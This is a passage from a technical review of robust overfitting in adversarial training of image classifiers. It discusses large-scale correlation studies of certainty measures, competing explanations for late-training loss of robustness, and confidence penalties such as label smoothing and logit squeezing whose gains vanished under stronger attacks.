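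Research on flatness is a reason for caution here. A network sits in a flat region if small changes to its weights barely change its loss. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that the loss surface became sharper as the robust generalisation gap widened during training, and that several methods with smaller gaps than AT also had flatter surfaces. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) also links flatness to robust generalisation. But a later study of more than a thousand models found that most measures of flatness either had little correlation with the gap or correlated with it in the opposite direction to the one expected.

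### A population of 1,344 models

That study was by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. It is the largest test of certainty-like measures in adversarial training. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks by combining eight choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10, WideResNet-34-10 |
| Training method | Ordinary, AT, TRADES, MART |
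| Attack steps in training | 1 or 10 |
| Optimiser | SGD, with or without adversarial weight perturbation |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 or 256 |
| Data augmentation | None, or random crops and flips |
| Extra data | With or without |
| Early stopping | With or without |

The number of attack steps doesn't apply to ordinary training, so the options give 192 ordinary networks and 1,152 adversarially trained ones, or 1,344 in total. One network in seven had no adversarial training, which greatly affects the results.

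Kim and colleagues attacked every network with ten-step PGD (PGD-10) at the usual limit of 8/255. The robust generalisation gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks resisted the attack on every training image, but none resisted it on more than 65% of test images. The team then used the training images to compute about twenty measures from earlier research, some on both the unaltered and the attacked versions. The measure closest to adversarial certainty was the average probability margin on PGD-10 training examples.

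To compare a measure $\mu$ with the gap $g$, they used Kendall's τ over all pairs of the $n$ networks:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{sgn}(\mu_i - \mu_j)\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_i - g_j)$$

They worried that this overall figure could hide different trends within the population. In Simpson's paradox, a trend that appears in every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. They therefore added two averages, written here for one choice $\theta_k$ out of the eight:

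$$\psi_k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{other choices}}\big[\tau(\text{networks that differ only in } \theta_k)\big]$$

$$\pi_k = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_k}\big[\tau(\text{all networks with the same } \theta_k)\big]$$

For the choice of training method, ψ is the average rank correlation (τ) within groups of networks that differ only in training method. π is the average τ within groups that share a training method, such as all the AT networks or all the TRADES networks. ψ is noisy because its groups are tiny. A group of two networks, for example, can only have a τ of +1 or −1.

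Over the whole population, the probability margin on attacked training images correlated more strongly with the robust generalisation gap (τ = 0.79) than any other measure did. Cross-entropy on the same images correlated almost as strongly (τ = −0.78), so lower loss tended to accompany a wider gap. Taken alone, these figures seem to support the view that certainty is harmful.

In an appendix, however, Kim and colleagues correlated the same measures with test robust accuracy. The probability margin had a τ of 0.60, again positive. The more certain network of a pair had the wider gap about 90% of the time, but it was also the more robust on new images about 80% of the time. The conditional averages have the same sign:

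| Networks compared | τ with the gap | τ with test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,344 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Same training method (π) | 0.59 ± 0.38 | 0.54 ± 0.20 |
| Same number of attack steps (π) | 0.48 ± 0.39 | 0.45 ± 0.44 |
| Different training method only (ψ) | 0.80 ± 0.14 | 0.73 ± 0.18 |
| Different early stopping only (ψ) | 0.59 ± 0.71 | 0.58 ± 0.50 |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations across the groups. Many are so large that readers can infer little about any particular pair of networks from the average.

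The early-stopping row comes closest to comparing the best and last checkpoints, and its result is surprising. Robust overfitting should make the network that trained to the end more certain and less robust, yet the average correlation between certainty and test robust accuracy is positive. One-step attacks may be responsible. Half of the adversarially trained networks were trained with them, and such training can suddenly fail, leaving a network with almost no resistance to PGD and much less certainty about the true class under attack. Early stopping can save the version from before the failure, which is both more robust and more certain.

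### Why both correlations are positive

The ordinary, non-robust networks explain much of the puzzle. PGD makes an ordinary network confident in wrong labels, so its probability margin on attacked training images is close to −1. Its training and test robust accuracy are both near zero, and so is the gap between them. An ordinary network thus ranks near the bottom on margin, robust accuracy and the gap. About a quarter of all pairs in the population consist of one ordinary and one adversarially trained network, and nearly all of these pairs should raise both correlations.

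The definition of the gap explains the rest, because a high average margin on attacked training images nearly always means high training robust accuracy. Among these networks, training robust accuracy ranged up to 100%, while test robust accuracy never passed 65%, so differences in the gap came largely from training robust accuracy.

Three invented networks show how the two effects combine:

| Network | Probability margin | Training robust accuracy | Test robust accuracy | Gap (points) |
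|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| AT, stopped early | 0.30 | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| AT, trained to the end | 0.80 | 94% | 47% | 47 |

The margin ranks the networks in the same order as the gap, so τ is 1. The margin and test robust accuracy agree on the order of two of the three pairs, so τ is 0.33. Without the ordinary network, only the disagreeing pair is left, and τ drops to −1 because the more certain of the two robust networks has the lower test robust accuracy.

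To exclude non-robust networks, Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis for the gap using only networks with a cross-entropy of at most 1.5 on attacked training images. The probability margin's overall τ fell only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.76. With the training method fixed, its average τ rose from 0.59 ± 0.38 to 0.77 ± 0.01. The weaker average in the full population probably came from the ordinary networks, whose gaps are all close to zero. Certainty predicted the gap about equally well within AT, TRADES and MART.

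They didn't report rank correlations with test robust accuracy for the robust networks alone, but their regressions give a good indication of the relationship. They fitted linear regressions on the cross-entropy on attacked training images plus one other measure, and recorded $R^2$, the share of the variation explained. Depending on the added measure, $R^2$ was between 0.86 and 0.91 for the gap and between 0.04 and 0.48 for test robust accuracy. Adding a measure can't reduce $R^2$ on the same data, so cross-entropy alone explains at most 4% of the variation in test robust accuracy. With the probability margin added, the regression explained 24% of that variation, compared with 91% for the gap.

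Among networks that are already robust, certainty on attacked training images predicts the gap very well but predicts robustness on new images poorly. This is roughly what one would expect if certainty mostly measures training robust accuracy.

There are signs that test robust accuracy rises and then falls as the loss on attacked training images increases, a pattern that a straight line would miss. In Kim and colleagues' scatter plot, networks with high test robust accuracy had a cross-entropy of between 0.5 and 1.0 on these images, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% to 37% for the true class. Networks with a higher loss had presumably not learned enough, while those with a lower loss tended to have wide gaps between training and test robust accuracy. Kim and colleagues concluded that reducing the loss beyond a certain point may harm robust generalisation.

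This is the finding most favourable to the adversarial-certainty hypothesis, since it suggests that a network can be too certain on its training examples, though it also suggests that a network can be too uncertain. But the networks in the plot differ in architecture, data and training method, so the range doesn't show how raising or lowering a given network's certainty would affect it.

The probability margin also adds little information beyond the training loss. When Kim and colleagues grouped networks into cross-entropy bands 0.1 wide, the margin's average correlation with the gap fell to 0.13 ± 0.16. The best remaining measure was the size of the loss gradient with respect to the unaltered image. Its correlation was −0.35 ± 0.16, so a larger gradient tended to go with a smaller gap.

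### Other models and stronger attacks

Kim and colleagues checked their findings on more than 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including transformers and networks trained on synthetic images. The probability margin and cross-entropy again correlated with the gap on all three datasets, so the result probably does not depend on the eight choices in the main experiment. However, the check covered only the gap and adds no evidence about the weaker link with test robust accuracy. Kim and colleagues also lacked full training details for these models and could not control for choices such as early stopping.

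Relying on PGD-10 is a more serious limitation. Kim and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack on all their networks would take at least a year on six graphics processors. They instead tested 30 RobustBench models and found that the gaps measured by PGD-10 and AutoAttack were almost linearly related, except for two models. One of these was trained by the margin-maximising method that also gave the lowest τ in the margin-consistency study.

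RobustBench models have already been tested with AutoAttack, so they are probably less likely than the 1,344 networks to have defences that only work against weak attacks. Very large logits can also weaken PGD, so PGD may have overstated the robust accuracy of some highly certain networks. There is no estimate of how much this contributed to the τ of 0.60.

Correlations across models can also change with the strength of the attack. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models' scores on many benchmarks with their robust accuracy at three perturbation limits, and some correlations changed considerably as the limit grew. A correlation found at 8/255 may therefore not hold at 4/255 or 16/255.

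### Newer predictors

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, looked for a better predictor in the weights. Their index combines the size of each layer's weights with the curvature of the loss around them:

$$\mathrm{WCI} = \sum_k \sqrt{\|\mathbf{W}_k\|_F^2 \cdot \mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{H}_k)}$$

Here $\|\mathbf{W}_k\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer $k$. $\mathbf{H}_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights, and its trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{H}_k)$, measures total curvature. A higher index should mean a wider robust generalisation gap.

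The formula comes from a PAC-Bayesian bound, a kind of guarantee that considers a cloud of networks around the trained one instead of that network alone. Let $\sigma_k$ be the spread of the cloud in layer $k$ and $\lambda$ a positive constant. The terms that Xu and Zhang kept from the bound add up, for each layer, to

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{W}_k\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma_k^2} + \mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{H}_k)\,\sigma_k^2$$

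A wide cloud makes the first term small but the second term large, because it includes networks with much higher loss. Choosing the best $\sigma_k$ for each layer gives $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$ times that layer's contribution to the index.

The index is not an upper bound on the gap, because Xu and Zhang left out the difference between the trained network's loss on new adversarial examples and the average loss of the cloud. They argued that this difference moves together with the curvature term when it is small. They also assumed that training had made the loss roughly quadratic in the weights. Their main evidence is that the index closely followed robust generalisation during adversarial training. As with flatness, following the gap over a training run is much easier than predicting it across a varied set of models.

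Certainty affects both parts of the index, even though the index doesn't include the logits. Under cross-entropy, the curvature of the loss with respect to a logit is $p_k(1-p_k)$, which approaches zero as the network becomes certain. Larger weights tend to produce larger logits. As certainty rises, the curvature can therefore fall while the weights grow, so the index could move in either direction.

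*S2O* (2026) derives a bound on robust generalisation that depends on how a network's weights are correlated. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) tests confidence and calibration measures on many models, and finds that they can be more informative about performance on corrupted images than about the ordinary gap between training and test accuracy. Those corruptions are not adversarial attacks, so the result doesn't directly apply to robust overfitting.

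### The missing test of logit variance

None of these large comparisons, including Kim and colleagues' study, tested logit variance. The probability margin is not a safe substitute, because an ordinary network that is confident in the wrong class has a very low probability margin but probably a high logit variance.

This difference could change the results a good deal. If logit variance ranked the networks as the probability margin does, but with all 192 ordinary networks moved from the bottom to the top, the τ with test robust accuracy would fall from 0.60 to about 0.11, and the τ with the gap would fall from 0.79 to about 0.30. Differences in logit scale between architectures and training methods could change both figures further.

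A useful test would leave out the ordinary networks, compare models with the same architecture and training method, and measure test robust accuracy with AutoAttack. It would also need to check whether logit variance predicts anything that training robust accuracy doesn't. Kim and colleagues released their code and trained models, so much of the compute-intensive work is already done.

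## Why classifiers grow certain on their training examples

Part of the rise in certainty comes from the cross-entropy loss itself. This loss never reaches zero, so a network that already labels an image correctly can always reduce its loss on that image by scaling up its logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.41 if the first class is the true one, and doubling them cuts the loss to 0.14 without changing the label. If the network labels the image incorrectly, doubling the logits raises the loss. Scaling them up therefore reduces the total loss only once the network labels most of its attacked training images correctly, which in adversarial training usually happens after the learning rate drops.

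If that were the whole explanation, certainty would be a harmless by-product of high robust accuracy on the training set. It could also be a symptom, if the process that makes the network certain also makes it less robust, or a cause, if the pressure to become certain itself reduces robustness. Accounts of robust overfitting disagree about which role certainty plays and which training images cause the overfitting.

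### Sudden confidence

In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) described a pattern they called over-memorisation, in which a network suddenly becomes highly confident on some training examples and stays that way. They first examined ordinary training on CIFAR-10, with no attacks. Shortly after the learning rate dropped at epoch 150, the share of training images with a loss below 0.2 (a probability above 82% for the true class) jumped by 20%.

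They then stopped training on these low-loss images, and the gap between training and test performance shrank from 4.84% to 4.63%. The paper also reports these two figures as test errors, which makes sense for a network that gets nearly all its training images right. The difference is only about 21 of the 10,000 test images. The second figure had a standard deviation of 0.19 points over three runs, so chance could account for much of the improvement.

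Splitting the low-loss images by whether their loss became low before or after the drop gave a clearer result. Removing only the earlier group widened the gap to 5.57%, while removing only the later group narrowed it to 4.42%. The network hardly forgot the later group, whose loss rose by just 0.01 once training on those images stopped. In these runs, only confidence gained after the drop seems to be a problem.

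In adversarial training, the number of low-loss adversarial examples also jumped as robust overfitting began. Lin and colleagues ranked the training images by loss twice, once with the attack and once without, and split each ranking into ten equal groups. The lowest-loss groups in the two rankings shared about 90% of their images, although the network had trained only on the attacked versions. Part of this overlap is almost guaranteed, because PGD searches for a high loss near each image. An image with almost no loss under attack will therefore rarely have a high loss without it.

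The removal experiment in adversarial training shows how much can depend on the attack. Lin and colleagues dropped every image whose unaltered version had a loss below 1.5, starting when the learning rate first fell. These are their results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Test robust accuracy | AT | AT with removal |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, best checkpoint | 52.33% | 55.48% |
| PGD-20, last checkpoint | 45.16% | 52.52% |
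| AutoAttack, best checkpoint | 48.02% | 42.87% |
| AutoAttack, last checkpoint | 42.70% | 32.90% |

Under PGD, removal cut the decline from 7.2 points to 3.0. Under AutoAttack, it nearly doubled the decline, from 5.3 points to 10.0, and also lowered the best result. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 22% for the true class, so the rule probably excluded most of the training set, not just the images on which the network was highly confident. Lin and colleagues suggested that removal had discarded useful information.

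They had more success when they kept the confident images but altered them with random augmentations until the network's confidence in them fell. In one version, this raised the final AutoAttack accuracy from 44.27% to 46.62% and left the best checkpoint at 48.4%. This reduced robust overfitting but didn't improve on early stopping.

### The case against easy examples

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, had already blamed robust overfitting on low-loss adversarial examples. They trained networks at attack limits from 0 to 10/255. Robust overfitting did not occur at small limits, where nearly all the training examples had a low loss, but it appeared at large limits, where some examples had a low loss and others a high one.

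To find which part of the mixture caused the overfitting, Yu and colleagues removed each in turn. The network still overfitted when they removed the high-loss examples at about epoch 100, but not when they excluded the low-loss examples from the start. Most of the harm came from examples that had become low-loss after the learning rate dropped. The researchers argue that PGD can no longer make these images difficult once the network has become more robust, and that further training on such weak examples damages the network.

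The proposed remedy keeps the loss on each example from falling far below 1.5. One version multiplies small losses back up to that value, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate on those examples. It reached 56.90% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 28.12% under AutoAttack, far below AT. The other version shifts the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss on low-loss examples, then computes the training update from the shifted weights. This version outperformed AT under AutoAttack, with accuracy of 50.70% at the best checkpoint and 50.32% at the last, compared with 47.99% and 42.08% for AT.

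The second version is good evidence that the remedy works, but weaker evidence that low-loss examples are the cause. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, adversarial weight perturbation, which shifts the weights for all examples alike, did nearly as well, with 50.09% at the best checkpoint and 49.85% at the last. Singling out the low-loss examples therefore seems to have added little. The removal experiment also closely resembles one by Lin and colleagues that looked good under PGD and bad under AutoAttack, so it is convincing only if its result holds under AutoAttack too.

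### The case against hard examples

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. Adversarial training normally uses one-hot labels, which set a target of 100% for the true class and 0% for every other class. Some photographs lie so close to the boundary between two classes that an attack makes them ambiguous, yet the target for the true class is still 100%. They regarded such labels as noise, even when the labels name the right object. They argued that the network fits the easier images first and memorises the noisy labels late in training, which lowers its robustness on new images.

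They offered two pieces of evidence. The first is that robust overfitting disappears at small attack limits, where one-hot labels are more reasonable. The second is that hard images seem to be hard for any network. When the researchers trained two networks independently and ranked the training images by each network's adversarial loss, the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.85. Neither is strong evidence, because Yu and colleagues explained the absence of overfitting at small limits differently, and the second finding shows that hard images exist but not that they do any harm.

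The remedy is a better test. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's predicted probabilities for each unaltered training image, and penalises predictions on the attacked version that stray from it:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f_\theta(x_i), \qquad \text{loss}_i = L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i) + w\,\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i) - \hat p_i\|_2^2$$

Here $f_\theta$ gives probabilities, $\hat p_i$ is the average rescaled to sum to 1, and the weight $w$ rises to 30 during training. If the network's past predictions for an image had low confidence, their average is spread over several classes, and the penalty holds the network's confidence down. The penalty has little effect when those predictions were confident, because their average is already close to the one-hot label.

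This raised a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 47.74% to 50.59% at the best checkpoint and from 41.84% to 49.62% at the last. Dong, Xu and colleagues also tried Co-teaching, a method from research on mislabelled data in which two networks select training images for each other and filter out suspect ones. It improved accuracy to 49.60% at the best checkpoint and 48.49% at the last, which was less than the improvement from keeping the suspect images with softer targets.

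In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) scored each training image by its learning stability, the share of training epochs in which the network classified the attacked image correctly. They then removed images, either at random or starting with the least stable, and trained new networks on the rest.

On CIFAR-10, removing about 30% of the images for AT, or 50% for TRADES, eliminated robust overfitting. Removing the same number at random did not, so the smaller dataset alone doesn't explain the effect. Removing up to 40% of the images, least stable first, lowered AT's best AutoAttack accuracy by less than one point.

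The least stable images looked ambiguous, but Dong, Liu and Shang concluded from inspecting them that the problem was not simply wrong labels. They didn't relabel any, so the experiment can't show whether the images or their one-hot targets cause the harm. They also didn't recommend removing the images as a defence, because doing so lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) provide further support in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average adversarial loss over a full training run. A network trained on the 10,000 easiest images showed no robust overfitting, one trained on 10,000 random images did, and one trained on the 10,000 hardest overfitted so badly that training failed. When they used the full training set, loss fell first on the easy images. Late in training,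 it fell fastest on the hardest images, as test robustness declined.

Liu and colleagues also estimated an upper bound on how sharply each network's output can change with its input. The bound was about 39 times as large for the network trained on hard images as for the one trained on easy images. It is loose, but it suggests that a network's sensitivity to its input could grow faster than its logit margins, so that the network becomes more certain without becoming more robust.

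### Easy when, and hard when?

Much of the conflict comes from measuring difficulty at different times. Yu and colleagues used the current loss at each point in training, and traced most of the harm to examples whose loss had only just become low. Liu and colleagues averaged the loss over the whole run, and Dong, Liu and Shang counted correct answers over the whole run. An image that is hard for 100 epochs and suddenly becomes easy when the learning rate drops counts as easy by the first method and hard by the other two, so the conflicting findings may largely describe the same images.

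This doesn't explain why overfitting continued when Yu and colleagues removed the high-loss examples at epoch 100. If hard images were the only cause, removing them should have reduced it. Perhaps images of moderate difficulty remained and the network memorised those instead. Or 100 epochs of training on the hard images may already have had a lasting effect, whereas Dong, Liu and Shang excluded them from the beginning. No one seems to have compared the two removal rules using the same starting point and the same attack.

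### An attacker that falls behind

Wang and colleagues described adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which adjusts the weights, and an attacker, which adjusts the images. A lower learning rate lets the trainer fit finer details but leaves the attacker unchanged, so the trainer can memorise patterns that the attacker relies on.

Suppose PGD adds faint dog-like patterns to a training photograph of a cat, and the network labels the altered image "dog". After the learning rate drops, the network learns to label this image "cat" by treating those particular dog-like patterns as evidence for "cat". Similar patterns in a new photograph of a dog then also count as evidence for "cat", so an attacker can easily flip the label.

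To check for such memorisation, Wang and colleagues collected adversarial examples that a network misclassified at epoch 60. When the learning rate never dropped, checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards still got fewer than 25% of them right. After the learning rate dropped, the network classified most of them correctly.

The account also predicts that if the network often mistook attacked cats for dogs in training before the drop, it should often mistake attacked dogs for cats in testing afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that this reversed correlation grew steadily after the drop and stayed near zero without one. The other accounts give no obvious reason to expect this, so it is some of the strongest evidence for any explanation of robust overfitting.

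Another result is hard to explain with the theory of noisy labels. Robust overfitting got worse as the attack limit rose to about 10/255, but became milder at higher limits. Under the theory, one-hot labels should only get less suitable as attacks get stronger, so overfitting should keep getting worse. One possible explanation is that at very high limits the network may be unable to memorise the labels at all, so they would do less damage.

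Wang and colleagues also tried strengthening the attack only after the learning rate dropped. Raising the attack's limit to 10/255 or 12/255 reduced robust overfitting, but raising it to 16/255 hurt robustness. Their main method, ReBAT, instead restrains the trainer by using a smaller drop in the learning rate and keeping the network's predictions close to those made with a running average of its past weights. On a PreActResNet-18, ReBAT's AutoAttack accuracy was 51.13% at the best checkpoint and 51.22% at the last, compared with 47.51% and 42.31% for AT. The reversed correlation between classes also largely disappeared, which links the improvement to the proposed mechanism.

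On this view, the false associations reduce robustness, and certainty is a symptom that appears because PGD can no longer disturb the network's predictions on the training images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) supports this view. It follows test images that a network classifies robustly at the best checkpoint but not at the last. The network still classifies the unaltered versions correctly, so it can still recognise the objects, but noise memorised from the training set seems to have reduced how much perturbation it can withstand on those images.

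*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the objective of adversarial training. It reports that the overfitting disappears when the attacker directly maximises a misclassification margin instead of the loss that the trainer minimises.

### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) gives the account that comes closest to treating certainty as a cause. It studies features that help to recognise more than one class, such as the wheels of cars and lorries. Wheels are good evidence against "cat" and "frog", but they raise the logits of both vehicle classes. A network that relies on them therefore leaves some probability on "lorry" when shown a car, which keeps its loss above zero. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further by ignoring the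 wheels and relying on features that only cars have.

Wei and colleagues measured how much each internal feature contributed to each class's logit on attacked test images, and then how similar these contributions were between classes. In a 200-epoch run, the similarity rose until the best checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had fallen considerably by the end. Comparisons of checkpoints are weak evidence of a cause, but this one suggests a plausible way that requiring near-total confidence could make a network less robust.

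Wei and colleagues' account is a better argument for limiting the top probability than for lowering the variance of the logits. A network that uses wheels to recognise vehicles may give an attacked image of a car high logits for both "car" and "lorry", and logits with such a near-tie can still have a high variance. A penalty on variance could therefore discourage the features that Wei and colleagues want to preserve.

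### What would happen if certainty fell everywhere

The accounts make different predictions about a method that lowers certainty on all training examples:

| Account | Role of certainty | Effect of lowering it on every example |
|---|---|---|
| Late memorisation (Lin and colleagues; Yu and colleagues) | Sign that an example has become harmful | Helps on examples fitted late, may hurt on those learned early |
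| Noisy one-hot labels (Dong, Xu and colleagues) | Cause, but only on hard images | Helps on hard images, unnecessary on easy ones |
| Hard examples (Dong, Liu and Shang; Liu and colleagues) | Symptom of fitting them | Helps only if the network stops fitting them |
| Weak attacker (Wang and colleagues) | Symptom of false associations | None if the logits merely shrink |
| Shared features (Wei and colleagues) | The demand for it is a cause | Helps if shared features survive |

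The gradient of a penalty on logit variance with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $2(z_k - \bar z)/m$, so the penalty would push hardest on the examples whose logits are most spread out. Late in training, these probably include many of the images that the network learned early and fits well. Lin and colleagues found that removing such images in ordinary training was harmful.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the label and the attack independently. It would copy one AT run into several branches when the learning rate drops, and use a reference run to identify the images that the network is about to fit. For those images only, one branch would use softer labels with the usual attack, and another would use one-hot labels with a stronger attack. If noisy labels are the cause, softer labels should help and the stronger attack should make things worse. If the examples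 have become too weak, the stronger attack should help. Wang and colleagues' success with stronger attacks favours the second explanation, but they applied them to every image.

A third branch would test whether certainty matters by rescaling each image's logits so that their variance stays at its level before the drop. If test robustness under AutoAttack still fell as usual, rising certainty couldn't be a necessary cause of robust overfitting. The controls for the first two branches would apply the same treatments to an equal number of randomly chosen images.

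### More data and larger networks

The adversarial-certainty hypothesis matters less where robust overfitting is no longer a problem. Robust overfitting still occurred in Wei and colleagues' 2025 experiments on the original CIFAR-10 images, and Rice and colleagues had already found that larger networks don't eliminate it. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, AT lost 5.2 points of AutoAttack accuracy between the best and last checkpoints on a PreActResNet-18, and 6.1 on the much larger WideResNet-34-10. TRADES lost 1.7 and 7.1 points. On CIFAR-100, however, Yu and colleagues measured a smaller decline on the larger network, 3.9 points compared with 5.2 on the smaller one.

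Extra data looks more promising. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) write that arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far is training on images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 1, 20 or 50 million synthetic images.

Adding a large set of synthetic images may help because the network sees each image less often. A standard run of 200 epochs on 50,000 images shows the network each image 200 times, for 10 million presentations in total. If the same run drew from 50 million synthetic images instead, most of them would never come up, and the network would have little chance to memorise any of them.

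A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the benefit of extra data depends on avoiding repetition. They continued training a robust WideResNet-34 on additional CIFAR-10 data at a low learning rate. With plain adversarial training, its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 52.01% to 54.11% after one epoch and 55.49% after five, then began to decline. Giving hard examples less weight and penalising changes in the predictions under attack raised the five-epoch figure to 56.99%.

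Few studies seem to compare the best and last checkpoints of networks trained on tens of millions of images, so it is unclear whether robust overfitting disappears at that scale or only starts later. Until someone makes that comparison, a gain from lowering certainty on the 50,000 original images is weak evidence that the leading models on RobustBench, which train on far more images, would also gain.

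## Penalising confident outputs, and when the gains are not real

If high confidence makes a network less robust, forcing it to be less confident should help. Researchers tried this in several ways before anyone had defined adversarial certainty. Many hoped to replace adversarial training with a method that needed much less computation, and the first results looked very good. One CIFAR-10 network that had never trained on an adversarial example seemed to resist attack on three quarters of the test images, compared with about half for adversarial training in the same tests, but a better attack reduced its share to almost zero.

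Softer targets seem to help in adversarial training, but the gains are only a few points, and lower confidence may not be the reason.

### Three ways to hold down the outputs

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot target with a mixture of that target and an even spread over all classes. With $m$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the target for class $k$ is

$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

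On CIFAR-10, a factor of 0.1 gives the true class a target of 91% and every other class 1%. At a factor of 0.9, the targets are 19% and 9%.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, worked out what this does to the logits. Let $M_i = z_y - z_i$ be the lead of the true class over class $i$. The cross-entropy loss then becomes

$$L = \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i\neq y} M_i + \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-M_i}\Big)$$

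With one-hot targets, only the second term remains, which keeps falling as the leads grow. With smoothing, the first term rises with the leads, so the loss has a minimum at a finite lead. If all the leads are equal, the minimum is at the logarithm of the ratio of the larger target to the smaller, which is about 4.5 for a smoothing factor of 0.1 and 0.75 for a factor of 0.9. In the networks that Fu and colleagues trained, the logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing, and from −0.08 to 0.7 with a factor of 0.9.

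When one class's logit exceeds nine equal logits by $M$, the variance of the ten logits is $0.09M^2$, so these two minimums correspond to variances of about 1.8 and 0.05. Label smoothing therefore sets a target for logit variance as well as for probability.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed the other two methods. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the squared distance between the logits for an image and the logits for its attacked version:

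$$\text{loss} = J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|f_\theta(x_i) - f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\|_2^2$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary or adversarial training loss, and $f_\theta$ gives logits. As a control, Kannan and colleagues also paired random unaltered images, which usually belonged to different classes. To their surprise, this "clean logit pairing" seemed to make networks robust too. They guessed that it worked by keeping all the logits small, and tested the guess by penalising the size of the logits directly. They called this logit squeezing:

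$$\text{loss} = \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta\,\|Z\|_F$$

Logit squeezing is the earlier method most similar to a penalty on adversarial certainty. It penalises $\|Z\|_F$, the square root of the sum of squared entries in $Z$, the table of all logits in a batch. The average squared logit for an image equals the variance of its logits plus the square of their mean, so when the mean is zero, both penalties shrink the same quantity. The main difference is that squeezing acts on unaltered or noisy images, while adversarial certainty is measured on attacked ones.

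### Gains that disappeared

Early results were encouraging. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported improvements on three datasets against four gradient-based attacks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Kannan and colleagues measured 86.4% robust accuracy with logit squeezing and 93.2% with their version of adversarial training, which takes far more computation. On ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing raised robust accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9% against attacks aiming for a particular wrong class.

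In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained their own networks with these methods and tested them with stronger attacks. On MNIST, they ran PGD for 200 large steps instead of the usual 40 small ones, from 10,000 random starting points. They counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed. On CIFAR-10, they used 400 steps and 100 starting points. Fu and colleagues used 20 restarts of an attack that picks starting points where the logits differ as much as possible.

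| Training | Dataset and limit | Usual PGD | Strongest attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74.83% | 0.15% | Fu and colleagues |
| AT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.24% | 49.13% | Fu and colleagues |
| Logit squeezing with noise | MNIST, 76.5/255 | 70.6% | 5.0% | Mosbach and colleagues |
| Clean logit pairing with noise | MNIST, 76.5/255 | 62.4% | 4.1% | Mosbach and colleagues |
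| AT | MNIST, 76.5/255 | 95.2% | 88.0% | Mosbach and colleagues |
| Logit squeezing with noise | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | Mosbach and colleagues |
| AT | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 16.0% | 6.7% | Mosbach and colleagues |

The adversarial training (AT) rows are controls. Stronger attacks lower every network's score, but AT networks keep much more of their robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the usual PGD attack wrongly ranks logit squeezing well above AT.

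The evidence for adversarial logit pairing is more mixed. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan's team had released and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 was enough to lower accuracy considerably. Kannan's team accepted the result but replied that the published 27.9% accuracy came from other, unreleased models. Mosbach and colleagues then attacked a second released model, which had been trained further on a smaller version of ImageNet, and reduced its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%.

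Yet pairing may add something when the network also learns from adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, a network that used adversarial examples only in the pairing penalty kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, while one trained on half adversarial and half unaltered images kept 7.3%. Pairing made almost no difference when added to training on adversarial examples alone (6.4% against 6.7%). These figures come from 1,000 test images, and Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the improvement was real.

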